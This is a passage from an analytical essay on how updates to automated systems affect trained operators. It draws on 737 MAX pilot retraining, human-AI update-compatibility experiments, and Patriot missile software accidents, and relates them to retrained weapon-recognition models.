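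The FAA tried to reduce this second problem by requiring training in which one malfunction causes several alerts and pilots must decide what to do first. Pilots must repeat the stabilizer trim, runaway stabilizer and unreliable airspeed training at least every 36 months. Either pilot may fly the takeoff exercise, though, so a first officer might only ever have watched it.

Pilots of the older NG also got new training, because the MAX investigation had exposed a gap in theirs. The NG has no MCAS, but its warning system, air data system and stabilizer trim are similar to the MAX's, so a faulty sensor or a runaway stabilizer could cause its pilots some of the same problems. FlightGlobal reported that the FAA also expected Boeing to apply the revised emergency procedures to the NG's flight manual.

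### Level B and Level E in the same entry

The FAA originally set Level B training for NG pilots moving to the MAX. Revision 17 changed the entry to "(E*) B/B". "B/B" gives, as usual, the highest grades in the table of differences. That table grades MCAS B/B and lists "No" for changes to flight characteristics and procedures. "E*" refers to the special simulator training that every pilot must finish before flying a MAX with software version P12.1.2 or later.

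The FAA kept Boeing's Level B result and added a simulator requirement. By the 2026 draft of Revision 22, the entry had become "E*/B", with no brackets and no Level B training grade.

Keeping the shared type rating is slightly odd under the FAA's own rules, because a variant that needs Level E training normally gets a separate one. The board had a reason to keep it because it had twice found through T2 that NG pilots could handle the MAX without training. The crews in the accidents had general flying skill on the type but lacked practice with a few particular failures. The asterisk let the FAA require that practice without making every pilot take a new type rating course.

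Type ratings are partly a matter of convention. Transport Canada aligns its 737 training report with those of the American, European and Brazilian authorities as far as possible, yet it refers to three pilot type rating designators for the 737 where the FAA has one. An army could similarly keep a weapon operator's basic qualification in force across many software versions and still forbid the operator to use a new version until they had practiced with it.

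The B for checking, the weaker half of the entry, means an oral or written exam or a self-test on a computer. Pilots have to fly the exercises in a simulator, but no examiner has to grade how well they handle the differences there. Their regular proficiency checks might reveal a weakness, though those cover only a sample of maneuvers.

### Tying pilots and simulators to a version

The FAA's *Boeing 737-8 and 737-9 Airplanes* (2020), a notice to its inspectors, explains the new requirement. An airline could not let a pilot who had qualified on P10.0 or P11.1 fly a MAX with P12.1.2 until the pilot had finished the special training. The airline had to get its course approved first and keep a record for each pilot. Under the notice, inspectors were only to recommend the training in writing to private operators, such as companies with their own jets.

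The FAA also required anyone running a MAX simulator to load a specified minimum release of the simulation data and make sure that P12.1.2 was active. They also had to check that the manual trim wheel took realistic force to turn. If it didn't, airlines could not use that simulator for manual trim training. Without this check, pilots might have learned from an easy wheel that trimming by hand would always work.

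Militaries would need an equivalent rule for retrained weapons. An operator who practices on a simulator running version 4 learns to expect the mistakes that version 4 makes. If developers send version 5 to the field before updating the simulators, each training session makes the operator more confident in expectations that no longer hold.

Even so, the FAA did not adopt version-specific qualification as a general practice. The requirement applied to P12.1.2 "or later", so pilots who had done the training were also covered for later versions until the board decided otherwise. By the draft of Revision 22, the rule no longer named a version and applied to every MAX. The board similarly lets pilots who know version U13 of the navigation computer's software qualify on U14 with Level A training.

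The words "or later" rely on later versions resembling the one on which pilots trained unless somebody reports a difference. That is riskier for a learned model than for software that engineers change line by line.

### What a small evaluation can show

The board carried out its final evaluation of P12.1.2 in September 2020, together with the aviation authorities of Canada, Brazil and the European Union. The four evaluated the software, the revised checklists and Boeing's proposed training, and concluded that pilots needed both ground training and a session in a full flight simulator before flying the MAX.

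According to *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations*, in FLYING magazine, the FAA used airline pilots of varying experience when it reassessed the MAX. Officials had decided that a more diverse group would give better results.

The FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Report* gives too little information to judge how well the approach worked. Revision 17 does not state how many pilots took part in 2020, how experienced they were or how often they made mistakes. The draft of Revision 22 states that the board "has no records of pilot experience" for any 737 it evaluated before the 737-10, so it has none for the evaluation on which the MAX's return depended.

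The number of pilots matters a great deal. When the FAA evaluated the 737-10 in 2026, it used eight. Suppose that one pilot in twenty would mishandle some failure. Each pilot then has a 95 percent chance of succeeding, so the chance that all eight succeed is 0.95 to the eighth power, or about 66 percent. The evaluators would probably see nothing wrong. The table gives the chance that a trial misses a problem completely, assuming that the pilots are a random sample and perform independently:

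| Share of pilots who would fail | 8 pilots | 20 pilots | 60 pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 43% | 12% | Less than 1% |
| 1 in 20 | 66% | 36% | 5% |
| 1 in 100 | 92% | 82% | 55% |

The position is worse than these figures suggest. Pilots work in crews of two and one may correct the other, so eight pilots provide only about four independent results. The manufacturer also proposes some of the pilots, so they are not a random sample.

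Small trials are much better at finding problems than at ruling them out. If two crews out of four choose the wrong checklist, evaluators can tell without statistics that the checklist or the alerts need work, and they can ask the pilots what confused them. Four authorities with different training traditions may notice different things, but they are all watching the same few crews, so their agreement adds judgment but no new data.

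The published accounts also describe no comparison between different kinds of training. To measure how much the simulator session adds, the board would have had to give some crews only the ground course proposed in 2019, then test them on the same failures as the crews who had practiced in the simulator. The case for the simulator rests mainly on the accidents and on expert judgment. Both seem good enough to justify a few hours in a simulator, but a regulator can't use either to determine whether the next software change needs the same training.

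The FAA separately set up an independent team of experts in aircraft safety, systems and flight testing to evaluate the redesigned flight control system, according to its *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022).

### What Congress required in 2020

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020 as part of a larger spending bill. It addressed both weaknesses that had let MCAS pass certification, in the information manufacturers gave the FAA and in the pilots the FAA used for its tests.

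The act requires makers of large airliners to give the FAA safety-critical details of systems that act without a command from the crew. The requests in the FAA's 2025 guidance are based on this requirement. MCAS would have been covered both because it moved the stabilizer by itself and because the MAX needed it to meet the handling rules. Boeing could no longer have argued that pilots would encounter the system too rarely for its details to be worth reporting. But the requirement works only if the information also reaches the staff who set the training, which did not happen with the redesigned MCAS.

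Section 128 requires the board to use airline pilots of varying experience when it evaluates large airliners. FLYING reported that the FAA issued the new procedures on December 27, 2021, about a year after the law passed. The procedures set no minimum number of pilots and no particular level of experience, so the board could satisfy them with a trial too small to find an uncommon problem.

### The 737-10 and its new angle-of-attack system

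The 737-10, the longest MAX, gave the board an early chance to apply these rules. In May and June 2026 it compared the handling of the 737-10 with that of the 737-8 through T2 and T3. For the first time for a 737, the FAA also listed the pilots, all of whom held the highest grade of pilot license. The figures are presumably flying hours:

| Licensing country | Pilots in command | Second in command |
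|---|---|---|
| United States | 5,500 | 4,427 |
| Canada | 21,578 | 2,600 |
| Ireland | 11,515 | 2,900 |
| United States (FAA staff) | 15,500 and 35,000 | None |

The range is wide, and publishing it is a clear improvement. Still, the least experienced pilot had 2,600 hours, so the board saw nobody new to airline flying. The two Lion Air pilots who died on flight 610 each had more than 5,000 hours, so experience alone did not protect them.

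The 737-10 has an enhanced angle-of-attack system, added after pressure from Congress, that checks the two physical sensors against a value computed from other measurements. CAPA's *FAA to review Boeing's proposed 737 MAX 10 enhanced flight crew alerting* (2025), a summary of press reports, described a plan to make airlines fit such a system to existing MAX aircraft, along with a means of switching off false stall and overspeed warnings. A way to silence the stick shaker would have removed a serious distraction on the three flights with faulty sensors.

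The board evaluated the enhanced system in Boeing's eCab, a simulator that does not move, and found Level A training sufficient. Pilots can read about how the system works, what it displays, and how the checklists differ between aircraft with and without it. Level A training covers only the enhanced system, and all MAX pilots must still complete the simulator exercises.

Whether reading is enough training depends on what happens if pilots forget what they read. Forgetting how the system computes its value matters little, but a pilot who forgets that an older MAX needs a different checklist could lose time when a sensor fails shortly after takeoff. The accidents showed that pilots may have very little time in that situation.

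The board did not evaluate what training pilots need when they move from an aircraft with the enhanced system to one without it. The draft refers them to the existing simulator training for MAX aircraft that lack the system. Many pilots will already have done that training, perhaps years earlier, and may since have got used to an aircraft that handles a bad sensor reading for them.

The FAA has evidence that training needs depend on which way a pilot is switching between aircraft. Some 737NGs have an older flight display. Pilots moving from the older display to the newer one need Level C training and a Level B check, while those going the other way need Level D training and a Level C check. The board also tested the move from the MAX back to the NG in 2017, so it has experience with this kind of evaluation.

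Airlines will need an answer fairly soon. The FAA certified the 737-10 on October 20, 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*), and the first deliveries are expected in 2027 (KJZZ, 2026, *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max*). New 737s must have the angle-of-attack and alerting changes from October 2027, and existing MAX aircraft must have them by October 2029. Airlines that already fly smaller MAX models could therefore fly both kinds of aircraft for two years or more, with pilots switching between them. The FAA posted Revision 22 as an undated draft, so the board could still add the missing evaluation before issuing a final version.

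The FAA's approval of the 737-10 also shows that regulators accept software with known faults. In late September, Boeing disclosed a problem in the latest update of the MAX's navigation software. Khaleej Times' *US regulator certifies Boeing's 737 MAX 10, clearing way for deliveries* (2026) reported that the FAA found no safety concern and certified the aircraft without requiring a fix. Boeing had reached a similar conclusion about the missing AOA DISAGREE message before the first crash, but this time the regulator knew about the fault and made the decision.

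Retrained weapons could bring the same problem of moving backward. If developers found a serious fault in version 5 of a model, they might return every unit to version 4. The operators in the toy example would then have to start checking small vehicles again, after months with a model that no longer marked hot delivery vans as armor. Some of the newest operators would never have used version 4. Commanders could easily assume that no training was needed because their units had used version 4 before.

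## Experiments on users whose AI is updated

The FAA's tests of the corrected MAX software probably involved too few pilots to measure how a change of version affects users. Computer scientists have studied this question with simpler tasks. They let people learn to work with an AI system, replace it with a different version, and measure how well they do afterwards.

### A game with an AI assistant

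*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea that an update can be compatible or incompatible with what users have learned about a system. The same group described its experiment in a shorter workshop paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019).

The researchers hired workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker labeled 150 boxes, one at a time, as defective or not. An AI assistant called Marvin recommended a label for each box. The worker could accept it or choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing.

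The correct labels were random, so workers couldn't get better at judging the boxes and could only learn when to trust Marvin. Marvin was right about 80 percent of the boxes, and its errors depended on features the workers could see. For example, it might be wrong about every blue square. Workers saw the result of each decision immediately, so they could work out the pattern.

Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. A worker who always accepted would earn nothing on average, because 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0. A worker who knew the pattern perfectly would earn 3.2 cents per box.

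Halfway through, the researchers made Marvin 85 percent accurate. One group got a compatible update. For example, if Marvin had been wrong about all blue squares, it might now be wrong only about small ones. A second group got an update that introduced errors on boxes Marvin had previously labeled correctly. A third group's update raised accuracy without changing the pattern of errors.

Compatible updates raised the workers' scores. The incompatible update made Marvin more accurate, but workers scored lower than they would have with no update. Their scores dropped after the change and then leveled off as they learned the new pattern.

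The workshop paper graphs these results but doesn't state the number of workers or the size of the loss in its text, so it is better evidence that incompatible updates can do harm than of how much. The payments also made a loss likely. For a worker who knew the new pattern perfectly, the extra accuracy was worth 0.2 cents per box, or 15 cents over the remaining 75 boxes, but accepting a single wrong recommendation cost 16 cents. At worst, a worker who kept her old habits and met all of Marvin's new errors on boxes where she trusted its recommendations would have earned 0.2 cents per box instead of 3.2. The researchers set a high penalty to imitate high-stakes decisions, which is a fair choice for weapons, but a milder penalty would have produced a smaller loss.

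### Measuring compatibility

Bansal and colleagues define update compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

C(h₁, h₂) = Σ A(x, h₁(x)) · A(x, h₂(x)) ÷ Σ A(x, h₁(x))

h₁ is the old version and h₂ the new one. A(x, h(x)) is 1 if version h recommends the right action for case x and 0 if it doesn't, and both sums run over all the test cases. The top line counts the cases both versions get right, and the bottom line counts the cases the old version gets right. A score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors.

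Suppose that an old target-recognition model is right on 900 of 1,000 test images and its replacement is right on 940:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

Compatibility is 850 ÷ 900, or 0.944. The updated system makes 40 fewer errors than the old version, but 50 of its 60 errors are on images the old version got right, where the operator had learned to trust it.

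A score of 0.944 is close to the lowest this pair of models could get. The new version makes only 60 errors, so even if all of them fell on the 900 images the old version got right, it would still get 840 of those right and score 0.933. If its errors were unrelated to the old version's, it would score about 0.94, the same as its overall accuracy. The score therefore means little unless the new version's accuracy is also reported.

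The harm also depends on how well the operator knew the old version. Suppose she can spot some share of its errors in advance. She checks those cases herself without making mistakes, accepts everything else, and keeps the same habits after the update. This is how many errors she and the system would make together on the 1,000 images:

| Share of the old version's errors she can spot | Errors with the old version | Errors with the new version, before she relearns |
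|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60 |
| 20% | 80 | 58 |
| 50% | 50 | 55 |
| 80% | 20 | 52 |
| All | 0 | 50 |

An operator who accepts every recommendation benefits from the update. One who knows the old version perfectly goes from no errors to 50. She still checks the 90 images that the system now gets right, but she trusts it on the 50 that it now gets wrong. The two versions are equally good for an operator who can spot about 44 percent of the old errors. So the better a military trains its operators on one version, the more an incompatible update hurts their performance until they have learned the new one.

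### How often updates introduce new errors

Ordinary retraining does little to prevent new errors. Bansal and colleagues trained simple classifiers on 200 examples, retrained them on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs. They measured performance as the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task | Type of model | Old performance | New performance | Compatibility |
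|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Predicting reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Credit risk | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Credit risk | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Deaths in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Deaths in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Every model improved, but in the worst case the new model was wrong on 60 percent of the examples the old one had answered correctly. These figures probably overstate the problem for a fielded weapon. A model trained on 200 examples is weak and may be right partly by luck, while a weapon's developers would normally start with a much better model and change it less.

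Recent language models have the same problem. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of openly available models in six updates, all of which raised average accuracy. They measured the "negative flip rate", the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong, which is 1 minus compatibility. In each of the five updates they mainly studied, the old version solved at most 125 problems on one programming test, and the new version failed at least 10 of those, so compatibility was at most 0.92. The models were released between 2023 and 2025 and were fairly small, so larger ones might do better.

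An operator who took extra care in cases where the old version was unsure would have some protection against new errors, but she couldn't rely on it. Sheng and Lu compared pairs of questions, one that the update broke and one that it didn't. On one multiple-choice test, the old model had been less confident about the broken question in 74 to 84 percent of pairs, depending on the update. On the programming test, the figure was only 44 to 64 percent, not much better than chance.

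Average accuracy can't show any of this. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) describes two hypothetical updates that have the same effect on average performance, even though one introduces a new error in 1 case out of 10 and the other in 3 out of 10.

### Training a model to make fewer new errors

Developers can train a model to avoid new errors. Training normally minimizes a loss, a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. It depends only on the right answers, so the training algorithm has no reason to keep the old version's successes. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty, which they call dissonance:

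new loss = ordinary loss + λ × dissonance

Dissonance equals the ordinary loss on cases the old version got right, and zero on others. The developer chooses λ, which sets how heavily training penalizes new errors. If λ is 2, a case the old version got right counts three times as much as one it got wrong.

The researchers also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities. This worked less well because the old model was less accurate and its probabilities were less reliable, and the new model learned those faults.

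The penalty lowers accuracy, but only slightly for the first part of the improvement. When Bansal and colleagues raised λ step by step, accuracy barely fell over roughly the first half of the range, then dropped more clearly. A model that has to keep every one of the old version's successes isn't free to learn the best overall pattern.

Image classifiers are closer to target recognition than credit scoring is. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, studied updates that add new categories of object. A new category can take over images that the model used to label correctly, much as adding a new vehicle type to a weapon's library might. Their method tilts the training in favor of the old categories. It also trains the new model on the outputs of two others, the old model and a separate one trained on all the categories. These are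 results for two variants of the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs:

| | Error rate on old categories | Error rate on all categories | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 25.55% | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Ordinary retraining | 28.40% | 32.88% | 9.15% |
| Their method, first variant | 24.68% | 32.76% | 6.09% |
| Their method, second variant | 25.46% | 34.12% | 6.02% |

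The first variant cut new errors by a third and left the overall error rate almost unchanged. The second cut new errors very slightly further but made the model worse overall. The rate of new errors seems to be measured as a share of all the images in the old categories, which fits the paper's other figures. If so, the first variant raised compatibility from about 0.88 to 0.92, and the updated model still mislabeled about one in twelve of the images that the old model had labeled correctly.

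All these methods treat every user alike. A doctor who mostly examines moles on faces would be badly served by an update that improves a skin cancer detector overall but makes it worse on faces. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) therefore gave extra weight in training to the cases a particular user had dealt with. They tried eight ways of doing this for each user and chose the one that worked best on data they had held back.

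The researchers measured success by the area under a curve of accuracy against compatibility, which is larger if a model gives up less accuracy for the same compatibility. Tailoring models to individual users increased the area by about 20 percent on average, though this doesn't mean accuracy rose by 20 percent. For one user, the area grew by more than 300 percent. Tailoring models to groups increased it less, by 13 percent and 5 percent in two datasets.

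The method did worse than the ordinary penalty for 6 of the 20 users. The gains tended to be larger for people whose cases differed most from everyone else's, at least in the first dataset. The "users" were students whose test answers the model was trying to predict, so nobody in the study had to decide whether to take its advice.

A military could in principle use the same approach to tailor a model to a unit that has spent a year in one region. But Martinez and colleagues note that the method assumes future cases will resemble past ones, so it could do harm when the unit moves. Tailoring would also create more versions. If ten units each had their own model, an operator would get a new version with every transfer between them, even if the developers hadn't released an update.

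### Whether users notice a change

Users can adjust to an update only if they realize something has changed. *Update Opacity* (2026), a conceptual paper, argues that a user's mental model can remain based on an earlier version, as the operator's did in the toy example when her unit moved from version 4 to version 5.

The argument is plausible, but it assumes that users already had an accurate mental model, and some don't. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) tested people on Stall Catchers, a task in which they watch videos of blood vessels and decide whether the flow has stalled. They had help from an AI system set up in one of three ways. Afterwards, 72 percent disagreed or were unsure when asked whether they knew what types of errors the system made. Most thought it erred equally often on stalled and flowing vessels.

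For 33 of the 52 people who answered that question, the researchers had tuned the system to favor one kind of vessel. Judging by how the settings were named, only 9 of those 33 correctly picked the kind on which it made more errors. An incompatible update would do little harm to people who don't know where the system errs, because they have little knowledge for it to invalidate. The Mechanical Turk workers had an easier task because Marvin's errors followed a simple rule about color and shape.

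Asking users their opinion of a new version is a poor substitute for watching them use it. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) studied updates that changed the explanations an AI system gives for its recommendations. These changes did not affect how readily people took the system's advice, but they could affect how much people said they trusted the system and how satisfied they were. An operator might therefore report more or less confidence in a new version but use it as before.

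*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) reports a much larger change. In one phase, the researchers cut the AI's accuracy at assessing a trajectory from 100 percent to 60 percent. They concluded that information about the situation helped people understand the AI's limits and decide when to go along with it, but none of the factors they tested had a statistically significant effect on how often the person and the AI agreed in the end. Retraining would rarely change a model that much, so its users would have a smaller change to notice.

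If people can't tell which cases an update has broken, software might be able to warn them. Sheng and Lu tried this by running both versions and sending the 10 percent of cases that looked riskiest back to the old one. In three examples, the better of two warning signals caught between 29 and 40 percent of the new errors. Overall accuracy clearly improved in only one of them, by 1.8 points, because sending a case back also discards answers that the new version had right. The best signal depended on both the task and the update. The most useful signal for multiple-choice questions became much weaker when the researchers stopped assuming that they knew which answers the old version had right, which nobody knows in the field.

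### Release notes, demonstrations and practice

The simplest way to help users is to tell them what has changed. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) considers "update cards" that would describe a new version's accuracy, limitations and biases, but argues that they would be impractical for a system that changes every other day. Even a well-kept card describes the model in general, so a user still might not understand why the new version treats a particular case differently. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but the MAX case gives it some support, because the Ethiopian crew had a bulletin describing the failure and still couldn't control the aircraft.

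Bansal and colleagues had similar doubts about retraining users. Experts may not have time for repeated courses, an update can change a model's errors in arbitrary ways, and developers often can't summarize the changes in terms people understand. The researchers consider training a useful addition to compatible updates, not a replacement for them.

One experiment suggests that showing people the right examples helps. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, recruited 308 people online and analyzed results from 280. The participants watched a software agent move around a grid, where it had to collect colored balls and avoid lava. They corrected its moves, and the researchers then replaced it with whichever of several ready-made agents best matched the corrections. Each person went through five of these updates. Three groups saw the old and new agents side by side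 and chose which to keep:

- One group saw them on the grid where they had given their corrections.
- Another saw them on a randomly chosen grid.
- The third saw them on the grid where their scores differed most.

A fourth group received only a notice that the agent had changed. Its members had to keep the new agent, which was worse than the old one about a third of the time, averaged over 18 grids.

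When an update was harmful, people who saw the grid with the biggest difference correctly kept the old agent 72.7 percent of the time. Among those who saw the grid they had corrected, only 42.0 percent did, which is worse than chance. The researchers had told everyone that updates could make the agent worse, so a general warning wasn't enough. The grid they had corrected was often the only place where the new agent had improved, and people seem to have assumed that it had improved elsewhere too.

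People who saw the more useful demonstration were about as satisfied overall as those who saw the familiar grid, and they gave their demonstration a lower rating for how well it showed the effect of their corrections. If a military chose its update briefings by asking operators which ones they liked, it could easily choose the less useful ones.

The study can't show whether a notice is enough, because the people who received only a notice had no choice to make. It also didn't measure how well people used the new agent on later tasks, apart from one final decision about whether to let it play for them. More people chose to let it play in the group that saw the biggest differences, but the gap between that group and two of the other three was not statistically significant.

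The result does suggest how to design short practice after an update. In the worked example above, 50 of the 1,000 images are new errors. An operator who practiced on 20 images chosen at random would have about a 36 percent chance of seeing none of them. If the developers instead drew the 20 images from the 140 that only one version gets right, she would see about seven new errors. She might then conclude that the system is wrong a third of the time rather than 6 percent of the time. An instructor would therefore have to tell her how the images had been chosen.

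This kind of practice can cover only the differences that the developers' test images reveal. There seems to be little published evidence on whether it restores sound reliance, and for how long.

### From the laboratory to trained crews

The basic result of the 2019 experiment on online workers should carry over to weapon crews. If an update introduces errors in cases where an operator trusts the system, she will miss them until she learns about them.

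The size and duration of the harm are much harder to apply to weapon operators. The workers in the 2019 experiment recovered because they saw the result of every decision. A weapon operator might find out weeks later, or never, whether a vehicle she identified as armored was a coach. She may also see very few real targets between updates. Without feedback, the drop that the workers recovered from in a single session could last a whole deployment.

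The workers also had a perfect alternative to Marvin, "compute", which cost them only a few cents. A crew that distrusts its system has to identify the target with its own eyes and sensors, and may get it wrong. An incompatible update could therefore be less harmful than the game suggests in one respect, since the crew's own judgment was never as good as "compute". It could also be more harmful, because a crew that loses confidence in the new version might stop using it in cases where it outperforms them.

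Crews have some advantages over online workers. Instructors can teach them a system's known weaknesses, so they don't have to discover those weaknesses by losing money. They work in teams, so someone else may notice a strange result. They also have more reason to take a briefing seriously than someone earning a few pounds for a 25-minute study.

A crew with only seconds to decide will probably check fewer cases and accept more of what the system recommends. If the crew accepts nearly everything, the new version's overall accuracy matters more than its compatibility with the old one. If the crew still checks a few familiar trouble spots out of habit, it may spend its time on cases that the new version handles well. The update experiments described above don't show which would happen, because the workers and online participants could take their time and worked without a crew, an enemy or anyone's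 life at risk.

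## Weapon accidents in which crews misjudged the software

In the update experiments, people who trusted a system wrongly lost a few cents or points in a game. Weapon crews who misjudged their software have shot down friendly aircraft, and one crew operated a system that could no longer track the missile it was meant to intercept. In the weapon cases, an organization also had to tell its crews what its engineers knew.

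None of this software was machine-learned, so once investigators had found a fault they could usually explain it in a few sentences.

### The clock error at Dhahran

The U.S. Army bought the Patriot air defense system to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2. Crews were supposed to move it often and run it for only a few hours at each site. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Army instead kept Patriot batteries (each a radar, a control station and eight launchers) in fixed positions to defend against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles, which flew at about Mach 5.

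On February 25, 1991, a Scud hit an Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery protecting the Dhahran air base did not fire at it. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit agency, the battery's computer had made a timing error that grew the longer the system ran:

1. When the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer used the object's velocity and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. The radar then processed signals only from that area, called the range gate.
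2. The system's clock counted tenths of a second since startup as a whole number. To make the prediction, the computer had to convert this count into a number with a fractional part.
3. The computer stored numbers in 24 bits. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, so the converted time came out slightly too small.
4. The error grew with the count. GAO's figures imply a loss of about 0.000000095 seconds per tenth of a second, which is what results from cutting off a binary tenth to fit a 24-bit register.

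An error that small sounds harmless, but there are 3.6 million tenths of a second in 100 hours, and a Scud covers a long distance in a third of a second. GAO's distances correspond to a target moving at about 2,000 meters per second:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 seconds | 7 meters |
| 8 | 0.0275 seconds | 55 meters |
| 20 | 0.0687 seconds | 137 meters |
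| 48 | 0.1648 seconds | 330 meters |
| 100 | 0.3433 seconds | 687 meters |

The Army's Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, said the system could not track a Scud once the range gate had shifted by 50 percent, which happened after about 20 hours of running. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, and its radar was searching in the wrong place.

This explanation is unusually well supported for an accident finding. GAO's auditors examined the relevant program code and repeated the key calculations, and Army officials generally agreed with the facts. The report establishes that the battery would have had a chance to fire at the Scud if the clock had been right, but not that it would have hit it.

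### The warning about "very long" run times

The Army could have learned about the drift earlier. Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and U.S. commanders refused to connect portable ones because they thought the recorders might shut the system down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders used them, and on February 11 the project office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours.

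Army officials confirmed the problem and released corrected software on February 16. But they thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed that other crews did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time. They never used the data to work out when the system would stop tracking, although the shift grows in proportion to running time, so a 20 percent shift after eight hours means a 50 percent shift after 20 hours.

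On February 21, the office warned Patriot users that very long run times could shift the range gate. It said that improved software was on its way but did not define "very long". The officials saw no need for more detail because they presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to lose its targets.

Crews could have removed the error without new software by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. An instruction to restart every eight hours would have been enough. GAO does not record whether the crew at Dhahran read the message, but a crew that did read it had no way to tell that 100 hours was five times the limit.

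The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack. Army officials blamed the delay on the time needed to arrange air and ground transport in wartime. The Army modified Patriot's software six times during the conflict, and crews had to shut a battery down for at least one to two hours to install each modification.

A release note for a retrained weapon could easily repeat the mistake in the February 21 message. A note that version 5 of the toy model "may be less reliable on long vehicles" would be true, but it wouldn't tell an operator how long a vehicle has to be for the warning to apply, or what to do when the system marks one.

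### Friendly aircraft shot down in 2003

When the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries had the job of stopping ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, although they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. They nevertheless shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of March 23, local time. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry's findings, reports that a symbol on the battery's radar display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight toward the battery. The computer classified missiles partly by their flight profile. Its criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide,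 not just those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado met those criteria as it began its descent.

The battery's crew also sent an identification signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically, but the Tornado's did not. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighboring battery. They had about a minute to decide and chose to fire.

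The inquiry listed eight contributory factors, only one of which included the crew's training. It also found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. But a crew facing a real anti-radiation missile could be killed if it waited, so the right choice depended on how often the computer's classification was wrong.

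On April 2, a Patriot battery shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot. According to a press account of U.S. Central Command's findings, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified its air defense headquarters, where staff also labeled the jet's path a missile track. Headquarters did not catch the error, presumably because its staff relied on much the same data.

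The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot missile defense a substantial success in the war because its units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles.

When many friendly aircraft are flying, a low error rate per sortie can still mean that many of the shots are mistakes. U.S. Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, although many of those flights may never have come near a Patriot. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counted only 11 engagements by these units, so the two friendly aircraft made up 18 percent of them. A developer who reported only the per-sortie rate for a retrained model would give its operators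 a poor idea of how far to trust an alarm.

### How automatic the Patriot was

Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had studied the problem with two colleagues after the war. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, report that in both Gulf wars, Patriot engaged ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode while the operators monitored it. They use a ten-level scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, whose middle levels are the relevant ones:

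| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests one action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves |
| 6 | Gives the operator a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the operator |

The battery that shot down the Tornado seems closest to level 5, because the Ministry of Defence says the crew decided to fire. The automatic mode used against ballistic missiles seems closer to level 6.

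The difference between these two levels can be small in practice, because an operator who approves every suggestion has the same effect as one who never uses a veto. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that its operators had learned to trust the software. Such a protocol would suit a heavy missile attack, when crews have no time to examine each track, but it was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. In a later paper quoted by Breaking Defense, Hawley concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect a fully automated one.

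### What crews had learned about the errors

According to Hawley, a series of operational tests before the war had shown the Army that Patriot could misclassify what it tracked. Developers did not fully fix the problem in later software upgrades, and information about it was not included in operators' training, tactics or standing procedures. The Defense Science Board noted that the encrypted identification signal had performed poorly in many training exercises, and said it was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

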